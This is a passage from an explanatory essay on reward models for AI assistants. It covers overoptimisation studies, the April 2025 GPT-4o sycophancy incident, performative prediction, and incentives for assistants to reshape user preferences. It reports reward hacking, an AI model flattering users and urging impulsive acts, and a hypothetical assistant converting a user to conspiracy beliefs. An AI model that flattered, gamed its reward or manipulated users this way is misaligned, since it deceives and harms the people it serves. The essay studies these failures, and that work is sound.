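where M is the number of comparisons. A developer who optimises harder than log M supports gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. Extra data helps slowly, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. In their experiments, which again used a large reward model as the judge, a curve of this form explained at least 95% of the variation in peak quality in nearly every setting. The result held when they made a third of the labels wrong at random, in the way that noisy raters might.

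Whether quality eventually falls depends on the reward model's largest errors. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that quality keeps rising if errors follow a bell curve, levels off if large errors are somewhat more common, and falls back to the level of a random answer if they are much more common. If the model makes its biggest errors on bad answers, selection can do worse than picking at random, even with bell-curve errors. With 64 candidates, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores, which have little effect on a reward model's average accuracy.

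They then looked for such failures in 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, including programming, mathematics and science, using 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in programming, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. One model's picks were most often correct when it chose between two programs, and their accuracy was about 6 percentage points lower when it chose from 32. Three others did worse than random picking however many programs they chose from, and were 8 to 17 points worse when choosing from 32.

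Overoptimisation was therefore uncommon in these tests, although 32 candidates may be too few to expose a rare trick. Ordinary accuracy identified the risky combinations almost as well as the researchers' special measure of the highest scores. The trick in the table, which accuracy can't detect, is possible but was not the usual problem.

Other researchers have deliberately looked for errors. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs containing a good answer and one that exploits a known weakness. On average, the models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs, depending on the model. They did especially badly when the worse answer had its cautious qualifications removed, and one model preferred the good answer in only 21% of those pairs. An AI system trained using that model's scores would probably learn to sound too certain.

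Developers can use disagreement between reward models to help detect such errors. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained five models on separate data and compared their average prediction with the choices of an AI judge. The prediction differed from the judge's choice in 24% of new comparisons. Among the tenth of comparisons where the five models disagreed most, this rose to 41%. Developers could send those comparisons to human raters, but the researchers have not yet shown that correcting the predictions makes a reward model harder to exploit.

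Most of this evidence comes from AI judges or from answers that a program can check. It shows how overoptimisation works, but the numbers may differ for human approval. A large reward model judges more consistently than a crowd of people, and a small model trained to imitate it may share its blind spots.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

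OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse.

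A small change in the weights of reward signals can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.4 points. If the main signal's weight drops to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2.

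The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

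The small reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments wrongly predicted what the gold model would prefer. In the ChatGPT episode, however, users apparently did like the new answers, so even a reward model that predicted every click correctly could have caused the same trouble. Herding can't explain the episode either, because users judged the answers privately. But they judged one answer at a time, and someone who enjoys a compliment today may not want an adviser who always agrees with her. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

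It is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It could have measured the data's effect by training the same update without it and comparing the two versions, but its account includes no such test.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Users' tastes probably changed little in the few days before OpenAI withdrew the update. But over months or years, an assistant could change what people want from it, and the reward model would then have to predict preferences it had helped create.

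Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In ordinary forecasting, a developer can compare two models on the same data, but when predictions are performative, each model leads to different data once people act on its predictions.

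When using a model changes the data it has to predict, "the most accurate model" can mean two things. A model is *stable* if it predicts the data its own use produces at least as well as any other model would, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A model is *optimal* if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data its own use produces.

This example uses the same mathematics as a coin-tossing example in the paper. Suppose that 60% of users would prefer detailed answers to brief ones if no assistant had influenced them. The larger the share of users the reward model predicts will prefer detailed answers, the more of them the assistant gives, and users come to like what they are used to. For every 10 percentage points by which the prediction exceeds 50%, the share who actually prefer detailed answers rises by 3 points.

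The developer starts by predicting 60%, and the share rises to 63%. She retrains the model to predict 63%, and the share rises to 63.9%. Prediction and outcome eventually meet at about 64.3%, where the model is stable. The optimal model instead predicts 75%, which raises the share to 67.5%. This prediction is 7.5 points too high, but its average squared error for individual users is 0.225, compared with 0.230 for the stable model, because users agree with each other more and are therefore easier to predict individually.

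An "optimal" model therefore isn't necessarily best for users, because it achieves its lower error by making them more alike. A stable model raises a different concern. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the data that a stable model produces can't refute it. If the model predicts that 64.3% of users prefer detailed answers, its developer will find that 64.3% do, with no sign that the share was once 60%.

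Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people respond weakly enough to the predictions and the measure of error meets certain conditions. In the example, retraining would not settle if a 10-point rise in the predicted share of users who prefer detailed answers raised the actual share by more than 10 points. Each round would then raise the share further, until almost everyone preferred detailed answers.

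### Which preferences should count

If an assistant can change preferences from 60% to 64.3%, its developer has to decide whether to serve the original preferences or the changed ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. The assistant can respect either her earlier wishes or her current ones.

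The choice is harder if the assistant caused the change. An assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction might learn that calming her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. She would then be truly satisfied with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

Carroll and colleagues model such cases by letting a person's preferences change at each step, partly because of what the assistant does. In one example, the assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one +100. Over three steps, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An assistant that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him, although he didn't want that at first.

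Using Bob's original preferences instead would protect him, but it can also trap people. A therapy chatbot that learned its reward model from a patient with unhealthy ways of thinking would keep encouraging those ways of thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count. Each either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. Under the most cautious rule, an assistant may act only if every version of the person's preferences rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing, so it will often do nothing.

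It is impossible to tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is bad. A teacher who makes a reluctant pupil read a difficult novel may also get −100 at first and +100 later, and most people would approve. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by changing the story behind Bob's numbers. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on their work, argues that besides caution, developers need a view on how preferences ought to change.

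Ordinary reward models may give an assistant less reason to influence people than Bob's example suggests. If raters judge one answer at a time, the assistant can't accept −100 now in return for later approval. But Carroll and colleagues warn that an assistant that looks only a short way ahead can have other incentives to influence people. Unlike these raters, users who click thumbs-up do so throughout a long relationship with the assistant.

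### How easily AI changes minds

These incentives matter more if AI systems are good at changing people's minds, and by 2026 they were. In text conversations, AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans and about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Most of the advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and length. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

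Covert persuasion worked much less well. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot secretly argue against people's views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. After eight weeks, the views of people whose chatbot had done this differed by only 0.034 standard deviations from those of people whose chatbot had not, in a comparison of 2,566 people. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of public opinion to about the 51st percentile. The margin of error runs from zero to about twice the estimate.

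A single openly persuasive conversation moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks with the covert chatbot, enough to take the same person to roughly the 63rd percentile. Part of the gap may reflect how much persuasion people received. The open conversation was all about basic income, while the eight-week figure includes everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, even any who rarely gave it a chance to persuade them.

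The covert experiment is the closer comparison for reward models, because an assistant that gradually changes its users' tastes would do so during ordinary use. Its results suggest that such changes would be small, at least over two months and for a political opinion that people already hold. They might be larger for tastes people have had less reason to think about, such as how long or how flattering an answer should be.

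None of these experiments measured those tastes. To measure them, a developer could randomly assign users to one of two assistants, one more agreeable than the other. After several months, both groups would judge the same pairs of answers without knowing their source. If users of the more agreeable assistant chose agreeable answers more often than the other group did, the assistant would have changed their tastes. If both groups chose alike, the reward model would at least have stable preferences to predict.

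### Popularity and invention

In the Music Lab, listeners chose among 48 finished songs. Musicians and writers also see what is popular, and may make more of it. Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, tested this with 1,008 people who drew black-and-white images on a 16-by-16 grid.

The researchers set up 128 separate markets, each starting from a single image. One participant at a time saw up to 12 of the market's most recent images, chose one, changed between 1 and 24 of its squares and added the result to the market. Every participant's goal was to make an image that later participants would choose. After 60 rounds, the markets had produced 7,680 images. In half of the markets, participants could see how many times earlier participants had chosen each image. Each of these was paired with a market that began with the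 same image but showed no counts.

Visible counts reduced variety. Two images in the same market differed in 16.5% of their squares on average, compared with 19.1% in markets without counts. Images in markets with counts were also more similar when compared using an image-recognition model, though the difference was smaller. These markets moved away from their starting images more slowly, and success was more unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.69 compared with 0.61.

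Gautheron and colleagues estimated that people choosing an image to build on followed popularity in 26% of choices when counts were visible, compared with 5% when counts were hidden. These choices mostly replaced random ones, which fell from 43% to 26%. Choices based on the image itself fell only slightly, from 49% to 45%. People therefore seem to have used popularity mainly when they had no strong opinion, much as the Music Lab's visitors used it to decide what to play.

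Counts were also associated with more cautious drawing. People were less likely to turn an image into something fundamentally different (22% of edits instead of 25%) and more likely to extend an existing pattern (23% instead of 20%).

Another 486 people who had not taken part in the markets rated the images. In the first 48 rounds, they found images from markets with counts less beautiful and less creative than images from markets without them. In the last 12 rounds, the gap narrowed and may have reversed, but the evidence for a reversal is weak (p = 0.14 for beauty). The researchers offer an explanation based on a simple simulation. When most images are poor, a big change is likely to improve one, so bold editing helps. Once images are good, a big change is more likely to spoil them, and cautious editing preserves earlier improvements.

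The effects on variety are clear but modest, and the task limits how far they apply. Each participant could change at most 24 of 256 squares, so nobody could start from scratch. A person editing a grid for a few minutes also has less at stake than a songwriter. Higher stakes could lead people to copy successful work more closely or to try harder to stand out.

### Sameness without visible popularity

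Language models also produce little variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, the source of the ratings of open-ended answers, Jiang and colleagues found that a model often repeats itself when asked the same open-ended question many times, and that models from different companies give strikingly similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, many models compared it to a river.

This differs from the image markets in more than scale, because a language model writing a metaphor has no count of how often people chose earlier ones. Its developers may have trained it on much the same text as their competitors used, or on answers from other language models. Either could make models alike before anyone rates their answers.

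Reward models could make answers even more alike without making any errors. Suppose a language model compares time to a river in 40% of its poems about time, and raters like that metaphor slightly more than any other. If a perfect reward model picks the best of ten poems, the user gets the river unless none of the ten uses it, which happens only 0.6% of the time. The metaphor's share therefore rises from 40% to more than 99%, although many raters would have liked another one almost as much. Each user may like her poem, but a teacher who reads 30 students' poems will notice that they nearly all use the same metaphor.

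This process can also narrow the next round of training data. Raters can only compare the answers they are shown, so if nearly every answer is about a river, the reward model will learn little about what people think of the alternatives. A developer can avoid this by collecting some comparisons of answers from the original system, or by including unusual answers.

To find out how much reward models contribute to the overuse of river metaphors, a developer could ask a language model for 100 metaphors before and after training it against a reward model. If most were already about rivers before this training, the cause would lie in the language model's earlier training. If rivers became common only afterwards, the developer could repeat the training with a different reward model to see whether the cause was the first reward model's errors or the raters' shared tastes.
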